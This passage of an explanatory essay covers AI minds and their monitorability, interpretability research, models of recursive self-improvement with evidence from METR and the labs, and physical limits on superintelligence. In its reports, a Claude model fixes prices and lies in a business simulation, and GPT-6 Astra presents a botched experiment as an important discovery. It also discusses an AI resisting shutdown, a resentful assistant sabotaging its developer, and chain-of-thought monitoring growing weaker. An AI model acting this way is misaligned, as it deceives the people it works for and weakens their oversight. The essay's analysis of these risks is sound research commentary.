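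Models also have very uneven abilities. Some could do advanced mathematics but answered that 9.11 was larger than 9.9. Others have obeyed dangerous requests when the prompt included near-gibberish that no person would find persuasive. Marks and colleagues think such failures come from a model playing its character badly, just as a novelist who doesn't know the boiling point of water can't write a convincing chemist. If so, a strange mistake may not reveal a strange goal, though it could still be dangerous in a place like a power station.

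### Can people follow its thoughts?

Many models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes this as a chance to spot an intention to misbehave, but warns that it may be fragile.

The UK AI Security Institute tested how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing down their working. According to 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models managed only six-minute problems. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch an AI's misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

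As models improve, their reasoning may become harder to monitor, even if nobody intends it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that predict text better can also reason better without writing anything down. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, reports that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, which OpenAI says it did not intend.

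People do most of their thinking silently, and nobody else can read it, so silent thought alone wouldn't make an AI's mind alien. We can usually guess what other people are thinking because we think in similar ways, but nobody knows how well such guesses would work for a superintelligence.

Researchers can also look inside a model, with more encouraging results. A neuron in a language model is a unit that adds a signal to the model's calculations when it is active. Many researchers had thought single neurons were hopeless to interpret, partly because one neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread such cases and can now understand most neurons, even in very large models. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis.

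Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar result at Anthropic in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by studying what each neuron adds to a model's output. One neuron adds the name "John" for two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

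You could understand every neuron in a model and still not understand its mind, just as you can know every word in a contract and miss the trap in it. The number of neurons involved also matters. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models needed for each word or piece of a word to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model, for example, needed about 20 times as many as the smallest.

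These results make it less likely that today's models think in concepts with no human equivalent. But Marks and colleagues point out about similar work that researchers may find mostly familiar concepts because those are the easiest to recognise. A superintelligence might also discover concepts that no human has, and researchers would have no names for them.

### Is the feared mind a projection?

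The idea of a cold alien mind may be based on people. In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, the writer Venkatesh Rao accuses people who fear AI of imagining "super" versions of human traits they don't understand, such as intelligence and intention. He says they see a program look 30 moves ahead in a game, conclude that it is becoming superintelligent, and then imagine that it has super-intentions too. Rao jokes that a printed bus timetable looks 1,000 moves ahead.

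One of Rao's readers added that the imagined AI can pursue a goal relentlessly, as humans can, but lacks the empathy that usually restrains them. On this view, the feared machine is more like a person without empathy than like an alien.

Rao is right that skill at one task doesn't imply skill at everything, as AI models' uneven abilities show. He also argues that an AI would deserve a special kind of fear only if it had subjective experience, and that a model trained on internet text could have at best a dreamlike experience of the world. But the argument that an AI would fight humanity requires only that it have goals. Rao wrote when GPT-3 was a leading model, and models trained largely on text have since broken into real computer systems during tests.

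Even if the feared mind began as a projection, training could help make it real. Models learn from text that includes stories about murderous machines, as Claude's paperclips suggest. Marks and colleagues cite work by Tice and others in which adding descriptions of badly behaved AIs to this text made assistants behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved ones made them behave better. Anthropic has therefore trained models on stories about admirable AIs.

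### Would a safe AI need human motives?

Carlsmith thinks it quite plausible that today's AIs have strange motives, and that more powerful ones will too. But he points out that today's AIs learn concepts such as honesty early in training, before developers start to shape their behaviour. Evolution could not have made humans aim directly at spreading their genes, because our ancestors had no concept of a gene. An AI can understand honesty without caring about it, but developers can at least try to make it care about a concept it already has.

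Carlsmith also thinks the danger of strange motives depends on what job the AI has. If an AI were going to rule the universe forever, even a slight flaw in its values could be disastrous, whether the flaw was human-like or alien. An AI that follows instructions and accepts correction needs to turn down opportunities to seize power, but its values don't have to be perfect. He compares it to a program that recognises cats, which may work in a very inhuman way and make mistakes no person would, but still be reliable enough to use.

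He thinks the kind of motive matters more than whether it is human. An AI that wanted as few lies as possible in the world might lie today to prevent five lies tomorrow, but one that simply refuses to lie would not. Similarly, an AI that wanted to follow as many instructions as possible over its lifetime would have a reason to resist being switched off, while one that just follows the instruction in front of it would let people switch it off. The second AI would avoid the reasoning that leads Omohundro's chess robot to fight its owner.

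This is a good answer to the claim that only a human-like AI could be safe, but it leaves a hard problem. Companies will want AIs that can pursue long-term goals, and an AI that can't break a rule may look for a way round it. One told to make money without breaking the law might lobby to make bribery legal. People would also find it harder to predict how an AI with strange motives would act in an untested situation. Carlsmith is more hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability than about a superintelligence, and he calls it extremely dangerous to trust that AIs with alien drives will turn down power when they are smarter than us.

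### Would human-like mean kind?

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* argues that if humans can bring about a good future, then sufficiently human-like machines probably can too. But a human-like AI could also be cruel, as people can, so it would need the social and moral motives of good people, which nobody yet knows how to program.

If Marks and colleagues are right, a dangerous AI would probably have familiar faults such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. In one simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 ran a business with the goal of maximising profit. It fixed prices with competitors and lied in negotiations, as some human managers have done. People could recognise such faults more easily than alien ones, but recognising them would not by itself remove an AI from power.

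Human-likeness could even give an AI reasons to fight that a paperclip maker wouldn't have. Marks and colleagues warn that an Assistant that believed people had forced it to work might resent them and sabotage its developer. This could happen even if the AI felt nothing, because the model would be predicting how a resentful character behaves. They therefore recommend generally treating the Assistant as if its welfare matters.

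Human societies survive many bad people partly because people differ, so honest people can restrain dishonest ones. A company may run a million copies of the same AI, all sharing the same character, good or bad. If that character includes a hidden desire for power, there may be no honest copy to stop the rest.

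## Why do many expect AI to improve itself rapidly?

An AI that was good enough at AI research could design a better AI, which could then design a better one still. Many people expect progress to speed up enormously once this recursive self-improvement begins. Better AIs do research faster, but each improvement may be harder to find than the last, so whether progress speeds up depends on which effect is larger.

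### Good's argument

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked alongside Alan Turing, imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass even the cleverest person. His argument, which Salvaggio (2026) quotes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is far better than any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
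3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.

Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The argument shows how improvement could continue without people, but not that it would speed up or even go very far. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, the second designs one that is 5% better than itself, and the gain keeps halving. No machine will ever be more than 22% better than the first.

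The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made the idea famous in a 1993 essay. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and he called the result a "singularity" because he thought our usual ways of predicting the future would fail beyond it. He thought this intelligence could come from AI, but also from linking human brains closely to computers or from improving human biology.

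Yudkowsky argued that a machine much less capable than Good's could start an explosion. His "seed AI" would need to be good at improving AI, but could acquire other abilities later. A program that was bad at running a shop or comforting a child might still start an explosion if it was a good enough programmer. This makes Good's argument more relevant to today's AIs, which are much better at programming than at many other jobs.

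Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each splitting atom can cause others to split. If 100 atoms split and each split causes an average of 0.99 more, the reaction will have died out after 1,000 rounds. If the average is 1.01, about two million atoms will split in the thousandth round. A small difference in the strength of self-improvement could matter just as much.

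### How strong does the loop have to be?

A simple model expresses that strength as a number, *r*. The model assumes that AI does all the AI research, at a speed proportional to the quality of its software, so an AI with software twice as good does twice as much research each month. It assumes that each doubling of the total research ever done brings *r* doublings of software quality. If *r* is 2, doubling the total makes the software four times as good. If *r* is 0.5, the total has to quadruple before the software becomes twice as good.

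Each doubling of quality therefore needs 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> times as much new research as the one before. But the AI now works twice as fast, so the doubling takes

2<sup>1/*r*</sup> / 2 = 2<sup>1/*r* − 1</sup>

times as long as the one before. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes 12 months.

| *r* | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling | First ten together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
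| 2 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months | 3.3 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months | 1,023 years |

When *r* is 2, infinitely many doublings would take about 41 months in total. The model must fail before then because software can't improve without limit, but after ten doublings the software would be about a thousand times as good, and the next doubling would take less than two weeks. When *r* is 1, quality doubles every year. When *r* is 0.5, the AI still improves itself without human help, but the tenth doubling takes 512 years, so fully automating AI research is not enough for an explosion.

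An explosion could also be fairly slow. If *r* is 1.1, each doubling comes a little sooner than the last, but the first ten still take nearly eight years.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses past research to argue that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns (*r* above 1 in this model) even if the supply of chips stayed the same.

### What the model leaves out

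Researchers need time to think of ideas and chips to test them. If experiments and thinking matter equally, and the number of chips stays fixed, doubling the AI's quality would make research only about 1.4 times as fast. With an *r* of 2, each doubling would then take 12 months, the same as the first, and there would be no explosion. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because better software could also let each experiment use less computing.

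Some of the work might still need people. If AI did 90% of a research project instantly but people did the other 10% at their old speed, the project would go only ten times as fast. Making the AI better wouldn't speed it up further until the AI could take over some of the remaining work.

Training a new model also takes time. The philosopher Toby Ord calls the time for one trip around the feedback loop the "generation time". In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, he shows that growth can't approach infinity by a fixed date unless this time quickly approaches zero. Suppose every doubling requires a new model that takes at least three months to train. With an *r* of 2, doublings would speed up until the fifth and then come every three months. The AI would never reach the infinite growth of the simple model, but it would then still improve sixteenfold each year.

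Other omissions make the model underestimate how fast AI could improve. A company that earns more from better AI can buy more chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* also points out that AI could speed up its own development by improving software, designing better chips, or helping factories make more chips. The two chip loops would probably be slower than the software loop, because factories take years to build.

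### Counting code and tasks

Companies already use AI for much of their research. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic admits in *When AI builds itself* that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

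Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its research is led by AI. It took about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 internal records. Claude studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. IT之家 (2026), a Chinese technology site, reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* that Claude led about 26% of the work by August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from general instructions while a person supervised. None of the measured work was fully autonomous.

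Claude may not judge its own contribution reliably, but its grading would have to be very bad to explain the whole increase. It is harder to say how much the 26% speeds up AI development, because a company can hand over a quarter of its work to AI and still spend most of the month waiting for a training run to finish.

OpenAI's figures are just as hard to interpret. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have a full automated researcher by March 2028. Its research department runs 3.1 eight-hour days of AI work for every day a person works. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) warns that this ratio measures how long the AIs run, not what they discover.

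Use of these AIs is growing quickly. Among the 10% of OpenAI's researchers who used them most, daily use rose from about $1,000 at the start of the summer of 2026 to more than $7,000 by the end of August. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson found similar growth among the company's researchers. OpenAI doesn't expect research as a whole to speed up as much as use has grown, because research has many possible bottlenecks and people still decide which ideas to pursue.

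### How fast are the models improving?

A more useful measure is how quickly the models themselves improve. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 studying this. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined unreleased models' test scores and data on computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score.

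Scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. That is nearly two years of progress at the old rate in a single year. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimate and the alternatives:

| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
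| Range under other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| All developers' models included | 1.4 times |

The interval is narrower than the true uncertainty because it covers only uncertainty about each model's score, not about which models to include, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later speed-up look larger than it was. Most of the METR team thought progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as before, but they wouldn't have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

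METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said that some experiments never happened because programming a single idea used to take a day or more. With AI, the researcher said, people try many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

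Readers can't check the 80%, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. Anthropic also had a reason to look impressive, since it was about to sell shares to the public and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. But METR took no payment and controlled its own conclusions. Anthropic had also publicly put its acceleration below a factor of two in August, so it wasn't simply promoting the highest number available.

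An explosion would require Anthropic's speed to keep rising because its models keep getting better, so a single doubling wouldn't be enough. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though staff described "signs of life". METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

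### Ten times the labour for twice the progress

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in its assessment, thinks the doubling is more alarming than it looks. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI must have increased research labour by much more than a factor of two.

Suppose half of past AI progress came from using more chips for training and half from better methods. If the number of training chips grows no faster than before, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Improving methods takes both labour and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally and the number of chips for experiments doesn't increase, tripling the rate of improvement requires nine times as much labour.

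Cotra's range for this step is four to nine times, but she raises her guess to about ten because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff reported a similar figure in informal polls, estimating on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence because people can easily misjudge how much a tool helps them.

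Cotra thinks that if better models keep increasing research labour, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But her calculation also gives a reason to doubt that an intelligence explosion is coming. If it takes nine or ten times the labour to double the rate of progress, it would take about 49 times the labour to quadruple it. AI companies might get that much labour by running more copies of a model, but each copy needs chips that they could otherwise use for experiments.

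### Naam's case against an explosion

The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam expects AI to improve very quickly compared with almost any other technology. But in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that AI's self-improvement loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He thinks progress keeps getting harder, so companies need exponentially more resources to maintain the same pace and may need better AI just to avoid slowing down.

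If the strength of the loop means roughly the same as *r* in the simple model, Naam's estimate would put *r* between 0.1 and 0.2. At 0.2, each doubling of software quality would take 16 times as long as the one before. An AI improving itself with a fixed supply of chips would almost stop getting better after a few doublings.

Naam wrote in September that there were no signs of runaway acceleration, and METR's assessment followed about six weeks later. Its main estimate is evidence that progress has sped up, but it doesn't refute Naam, because research can speed up for a while as AI takes over more of the work, even if the self-improvement loop is weak. Once AI does all the work, research can get faster only if the AI or its resources improve further.

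Companies may also gain less from each AI they add. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that adding more AIs to a problem will produce more repetition and wasted effort. If 999 copies of a model have already tried the obvious idea, the thousandth copy will probably try it too. The essay also draws on Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's argument that the more scientists learn about intelligence, the harder it becomes to learn more.

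Salvaggio describes an experiment that supports some of these doubts. A research team gave AI models questions from papers submitted to a major AI conference but not yet published. The models had to design and run their own studies, and the human researchers graded them. The models could build the software for an experiment, but they kept pursuing approaches that had clearly failed and didn't use feedback well. That is a serious weakness in a researcher, though it may not last. The experiment tested what those models could do in the summer of 2026, so it doesn't show how strong the loop would be once models overcame the problem.

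### Will AI research go the way of mathematics?

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Musk, thinks such weaknesses may matter less than they seem to. Earlier in 2026 he thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. By November he expected it by 2030, largely because of developments in mathematics.

In 2023, a leading model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, as Patel (2026) recalls in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. A year later, models could solve almost none of the problems in a high-school competition. In 2025, they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in the autumn of 2026 an AI took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics.

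Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful mathematical questions or find deep new fields to study. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either.

Patel thinks this kind of skill will be even more useful in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true as well as solve problems, while AI companies will happily use a training method that works even if nobody understands why. His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers published in 2017. Several of its main ideas were already known, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented it two years earlier. An AI that patiently tried combinations of known ideas might find the next such design much sooner than people would.

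This is a good reason to expect AI to become a very capable researcher quite suddenly, but a weaker reason to expect the research itself to go equally fast. Checking a proof takes much less computing than testing a new way to train a huge model. If a full-scale test took a month and used all of a company's chips, the company could run only 12 a year, even if its AIs proposed a million good ideas. Companies can test ideas on small models first, but some methods that help a small model don't help a large one.

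### The warning of September 2026

On September 28, more than 20 researchers warned that automating AI research could cause an intelligence explosion. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They thought an explosion could compress years of progress into months or less. In one of their scenarios, a year of advances takes weeks (Olson, 2026, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*).

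One reason is that a company can copy an AI researcher far more easily than it can train a human one. Once an AI matched human experts at research, a single developer could, by one estimate, run a workforce equal to millions of the best human researchers. If this gave a company a thousand times its current research labour but no extra chips for experiments, and labour and experiments mattered equally, its research would go about 32 times as fast. It could do a year's worth of research in about 12 days, though discoveries would become harder to make.

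The authors said an explosion was far from certain. A shortage of computing power, tasks that are hard to automate, diminishing returns or slow training runs could each prevent it. They still wanted governments to act early, because "once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close". They proposed requiring companies to report incidents, having independent evaluators examine the companies' work, and giving governments the power to pause or slow the automation of AI research.

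Pachocki and Clark can see evidence that outsiders can't, but they also work for companies that gain if investors expect rapid progress. Hinton left Google in 2023 and has warned about AI's dangers since. It would also be odd for a company's leaders to advertise its technology by asking governments for the power to stop it. So the warning is good evidence that some of the best-informed people take an explosion seriously, but it doesn't measure how strong the loop is.

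### Which way have forecasts been wrong?

The earliest forecasts were too optimistic about when such machines would arrive. Good thought people would probably build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century, and the thirty-year period Vinge predicted ended in 2023.

Benjamin Todd scored recent AI forecasts in October 2026 and found that most had been too cautious, although company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd was more optimistic than most, but he had predicted that the best model would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September.

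Forecasts of how much AI would speed up research have also been too low. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's main estimate for Anthropic was 1.9 times.

Some people who expected fast progress now expect full automation of AI research soon. Lermen (2026) reports that in May 2026 Clark gave a 60% chance that AI research would need no human involvement by the end of 2028. Todd extended the trend in Anthropic's figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. But a company usually automates its easiest tasks first, so the last quarter of the work could take much longer than the first.

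The forecasting record is a good reason not to dismiss these dates just because they sound extreme, but it is less useful for estimating *r*. Forecasters may have underestimated progress because companies bought more chips than expected, and progress that comes from buying chips could slow when the money runs out. Even if AI did all the research by 2028, an *r* below 1 would make each doubling of software quality take longer than the last unless companies kept adding chips.

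### What to measure next

Naam and Cotra disagree about how strongly better AI speeds up the search for even better AI. Most published figures don't measure this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much research AI does, how well people oversee it, and how the company divides its computing power. Lee and Thompson's *The five most important debates in AI right now* (2026) lists signs that self-improvement is near, such as AI moving from fixing a known bug to solving an open-ended problem. These measures and signs would all help show when AI could take over the research, but not whether progress would then speed up.

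Researchers could measure how much computing it takes to train a model to a fixed level of ability. Each time better methods halve that amount, software quality has doubled in one useful sense. They could then estimate how much more research each halving takes than the one before.

They would also need to know how much a better model speeds up research. A company could randomly assign its newest model to some teams and an older one to others, and give every team the same number of chips. It could then compare how quickly the teams found better training methods. Without random assignment, the best researchers might get the newest model first and make it look more useful than it is.

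Suppose the newer model's software is twice as good as the older one's, and the next doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last. If teams with the newer model work 1.7 times as fast, the next doubling will take about 12% less time than the last, and progress will speed up. If they work only 1.3 times as fast, it will take about 15% longer. The company would have to repeat the test with later models, because the loop could weaken as ideas became harder to find.

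Outsiders can't make this calculation yet. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* found that public evidence about the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. METR saw Anthropic's estimates of how quickly its methods were improving, but Anthropic removed them from the published assessment.

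## How god-like could its powers be?

Even a very fast intelligence explosion would not necessarily make an AI more powerful. A brilliant prisoner may be able to change less of the world than a dull president. An AI's power depends on its intelligence, its machines, money and access, and how much resistance it meets. Its power can grow while its intelligence stays the same, for example when a company gives its model control of the payroll. Whether a superintelligence could do almost anything it wanted therefore depends on how much of the world it could change by thinking.

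### Speed, copies and coordination

A machine could outdo people just by working faster, even if it never had an idea that people couldn't have. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) quotes Patel as saying that today's AIs already work at about ten times human speed. A person works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so an AI working nonstop at ten times human speed would do about 42 weeks of human work every week.

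Copying an AI multiplies the work it can do. Each new surgeon takes more than a decade to train, but a developer that has trained one AI can run copies of it on every suitable chip it owns. If each copy needed eight chips, a company with a million chips could run 125,000 copies, which would do as much work as about five million people. The gain would be smaller if the copies repeated one another's work. Smith notes that Naam thinks large groups of AI agents are less effective than many people believe.

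Copies might also cooperate better than people do. Armies work hard to prevent desertion and rivalry, but copies that shared a goal wouldn't compete for promotion. They could often coordinate without communicating. Two friends who lose each other in a strange city have to guess where the other will wait, but two copies of an AI with the same information would probably choose the same place.

But the copies wouldn't coordinate perfectly. Copies with different instructions can work against each other, as two copies of Claude did in Payne's war game. Copies also share weaknesses. If five independent guards each have a 10% chance of falling for a trick, the chance that all five fall for it is one in 100,000, but that chance could be close to 10% if the guards are copies of one AI.

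Better thinking can achieve things that more thinking can't. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against more than 50,000 people, who discussed their moves online and voted on them. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) gives a more recent example, in which a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Generations of mathematicians had failed to prove this conjecture about prime numbers since 1859.

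### From chimpanzees to humans

People who expect an AI to have enormous power often point to the gap between humans and chimpanzees. Our brains are only about three times as large as theirs and are similar in design, yet we have walked on the Moon and chimpanzees survive mostly where we let them. An AI as far beyond us as we are beyond chimpanzees might do things we can't imagine.

But intelligence alone gave humans little of this power. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and for more than 95% of that time nobody farmed, wrote or built a city, although people's brains were about as large as ours. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved in a part of Australia where the Yandruwandha people had lived for thousands of years. They were no less intelligent than the Yandruwandha, but they hadn't learned to prepare the local food properly. Most human power comes from accumulated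 culture, the knowledge and tools that each generation inherits and adds to.

The gap between chimpanzees and humans may therefore reflect one unusual step, in which our ancestors became much better at building on one another's discoveries. A mind smarter than ours wouldn't necessarily make another step of that size.

Culture could still help an AI a great deal, because it wouldn't have to start from nothing. Language models have already learned from much of what people have written, and one copy of an AI could share a discovery with all the others the same day. An AI would find it harder to acquire what people haven't written down, such as a welder's feel for hot metal, and it couldn't get physical resources such as factories just by reading about them.

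### Waiting for the world

Physical law limits even a perfect thinker. Nothing travels faster than light, which can take 20 minutes to reach Mars. For an AI that thought a thousand times as fast as a person, those 20 minutes would be like two weeks. An AI spread over several stars couldn't act as a single mind, because sending a question from the Sun to the nearest star and getting an answer would take more than eight years.

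George Hotz, a programmer, once expected a sudden intelligence explosion but changed his mind after running a hardware company. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (2026), he writes that no AI's output, however clever, can turn lead into gold. Physicists have in fact made gold from lead in a particle accelerator, but even knowing how, they produced only about 29 trillionths of a gram over several years.

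Hotz's more practical complaint is that the physical world is slow and full of faults. "Claude chanting by the engine won't make the boat move faster", he writes. Suppliers send the wrong part, and a device that worked yesterday fails after 20 minutes. Making a chip takes three months, and cheap shipping from China takes three weeks.

Science has similar delays. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly argued against "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argued that nobody could work out how cells age just by reading and thinking, because the existing data aren't good enough, and experiments take as long as the processes in the cells. Simulations help, but they run faster than reality only because they leave something out, so scientists still have to check them against the real thing.

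Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's might notice something in old data that everyone else had missed, so Kelly's claim that they would learn nothing new without a particle collider goes too far. A better thinker also needs fewer experiments. Suppose a chip has a fault with 1,024 possible causes, and each test requires a new chip that takes three months to make. An engineer who tested one cause at a time would need about 128 years on average. One who designed each test to rule out half of the remaining causes would need ten tests, or two and a half years. A still better engineer might plan all ten tests in advance, make the ten chips together and have the answer in three months.

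No engineer could get a product sooner than the factory can make it. In most research, the next question also depends on the last answer, so scientists can't run all their experiments at once.

### Hard problems and chaos

Some problems become harder so quickly that faster computers barely help. If making a problem one step larger doubles the work, a computer a million times as fast can solve one only about 20 steps larger in the same time. In 1981 the mathematicians Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that the work needed to find out who would win at chess with perfect play grows exponentially as the board gets larger, whatever the method.

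This limit offers less protection than it seems to. For many other problems, people only suspect that no shortcut exists, so an AI might find one. An AI also rarely needs a perfect answer; AlphaZero doesn't play perfect chess, but it plays well enough to beat any human player.

Chaos sets a different limit, because small errors in what a forecaster knows grow until they ruin the forecast. Suppose the errors in a weather forecast double every two days. An error of size *e* then grows after *t* days to

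*e* × 2<sup>*t*/2</sup>

Errors double five times in ten days, so a forecast that stays accurate for ten more days has to start with errors 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 times smaller. Weather stations that measured temperature to within half a degree would have to measure it to within about 0.016 of a degree. For 20 more days, the measurements would have to be 1,024 times finer. A cleverer forecaster can't avoid this, because the example already assumes a perfect theory of the weather. Real weather may be even less predictable, since very small errors tend to grow faster than large ones.

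Still, an agent can control things it can't predict. A sailor doesn't know next week's wind but can cross an ocean by adjusting the sails. Similarly, an AI couldn't foresee what voters would argue about in ten years, but it might become very good at winning each argument as it arose.

### Is there such a thing as "smarter than humans"?

In his essay, Kelly also argued against the idea that intelligence is a single quantity, like loudness, that engineers can keep turning up. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and nobody can rank a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla on one scale. Kelly concluded that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He expected many kinds of machine mind, each better than us at some things but none better at everything. He thought specialists would outperform a mind designed to do everything, because engineers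 always have to make trade-offs.

He also suspected that intelligence has limits, since no known physical quantity is infinite, and asked why humans might not already be at the maximum. He found no evidence that AI was improving exponentially, "no matter how you measure it".

Later progress has most clearly undermined Kelly's last claim, that there was no exponential growth on any measure. According to Williams, the length of the software tasks that the best AIs can complete half the time has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. Length here means how long the tasks take skilled people. It isn't the same thing as intelligence, but Kelly's claim covered any measure.

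His prediction about specialists has also done badly. Claude, which helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, also writes emails and plans holidays. The podcaster Patel (2026) argues in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that advances in AI spread because intelligence is general. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it turned out to be good at producing images. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and the models became useful in many other fields. The proofs of 2026 also make it hard to believe that nothing could be better at mathematics than humans.

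Kelly's claim that intelligence has many dimensions is better supported, since which AI model scores higher depends on the subject. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 on the Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but Fable led in software engineering by 167 to 164.

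However, a machine could surpass people even if intelligence can't be measured on a single scale. An athlete who runs faster and lifts more than another is ahead, whichever skill matters more. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence likewise requires only that the machine be far better than people in practically every field. Any limits on intelligence may also be far above human level. Speed has a limit, but light travels about a million times as fast as an airliner. Kelly himself thought a superhuman AI very unlikely rather than impossible.

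### Famous proofs and ordinary work

In the autumn of 2026, AI had several successes that few people had expected so soon. Besides the Riemann hypothesis, it solved the Navier–Stokes problem, another Millennium Prize problem, about the equations for flowing fluids. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. AI systems also found thousands of unknown security flaws in widely used software in 2026.

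In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI tested six leading models in November on tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of employees, not even the two with the highest scores on its Capabilities Index.

In an earlier round of the tests, the two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but gave them too little room to finish their answers. As a result, 22% of the runs produced no answer, and Astra presented this as an important discovery about the models. Fable 5.1, asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, made one too crowded to read easily. Either piece of work might have been useful as a draft, but a manager would have sent it back.

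Epoch's result is limited by how the tasks were chosen. Hong and colleagues removed the task of making a basic chart because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt. If testers drop each task that AI masters, the remaining tasks will always be ones that AI fails, however much it improves.

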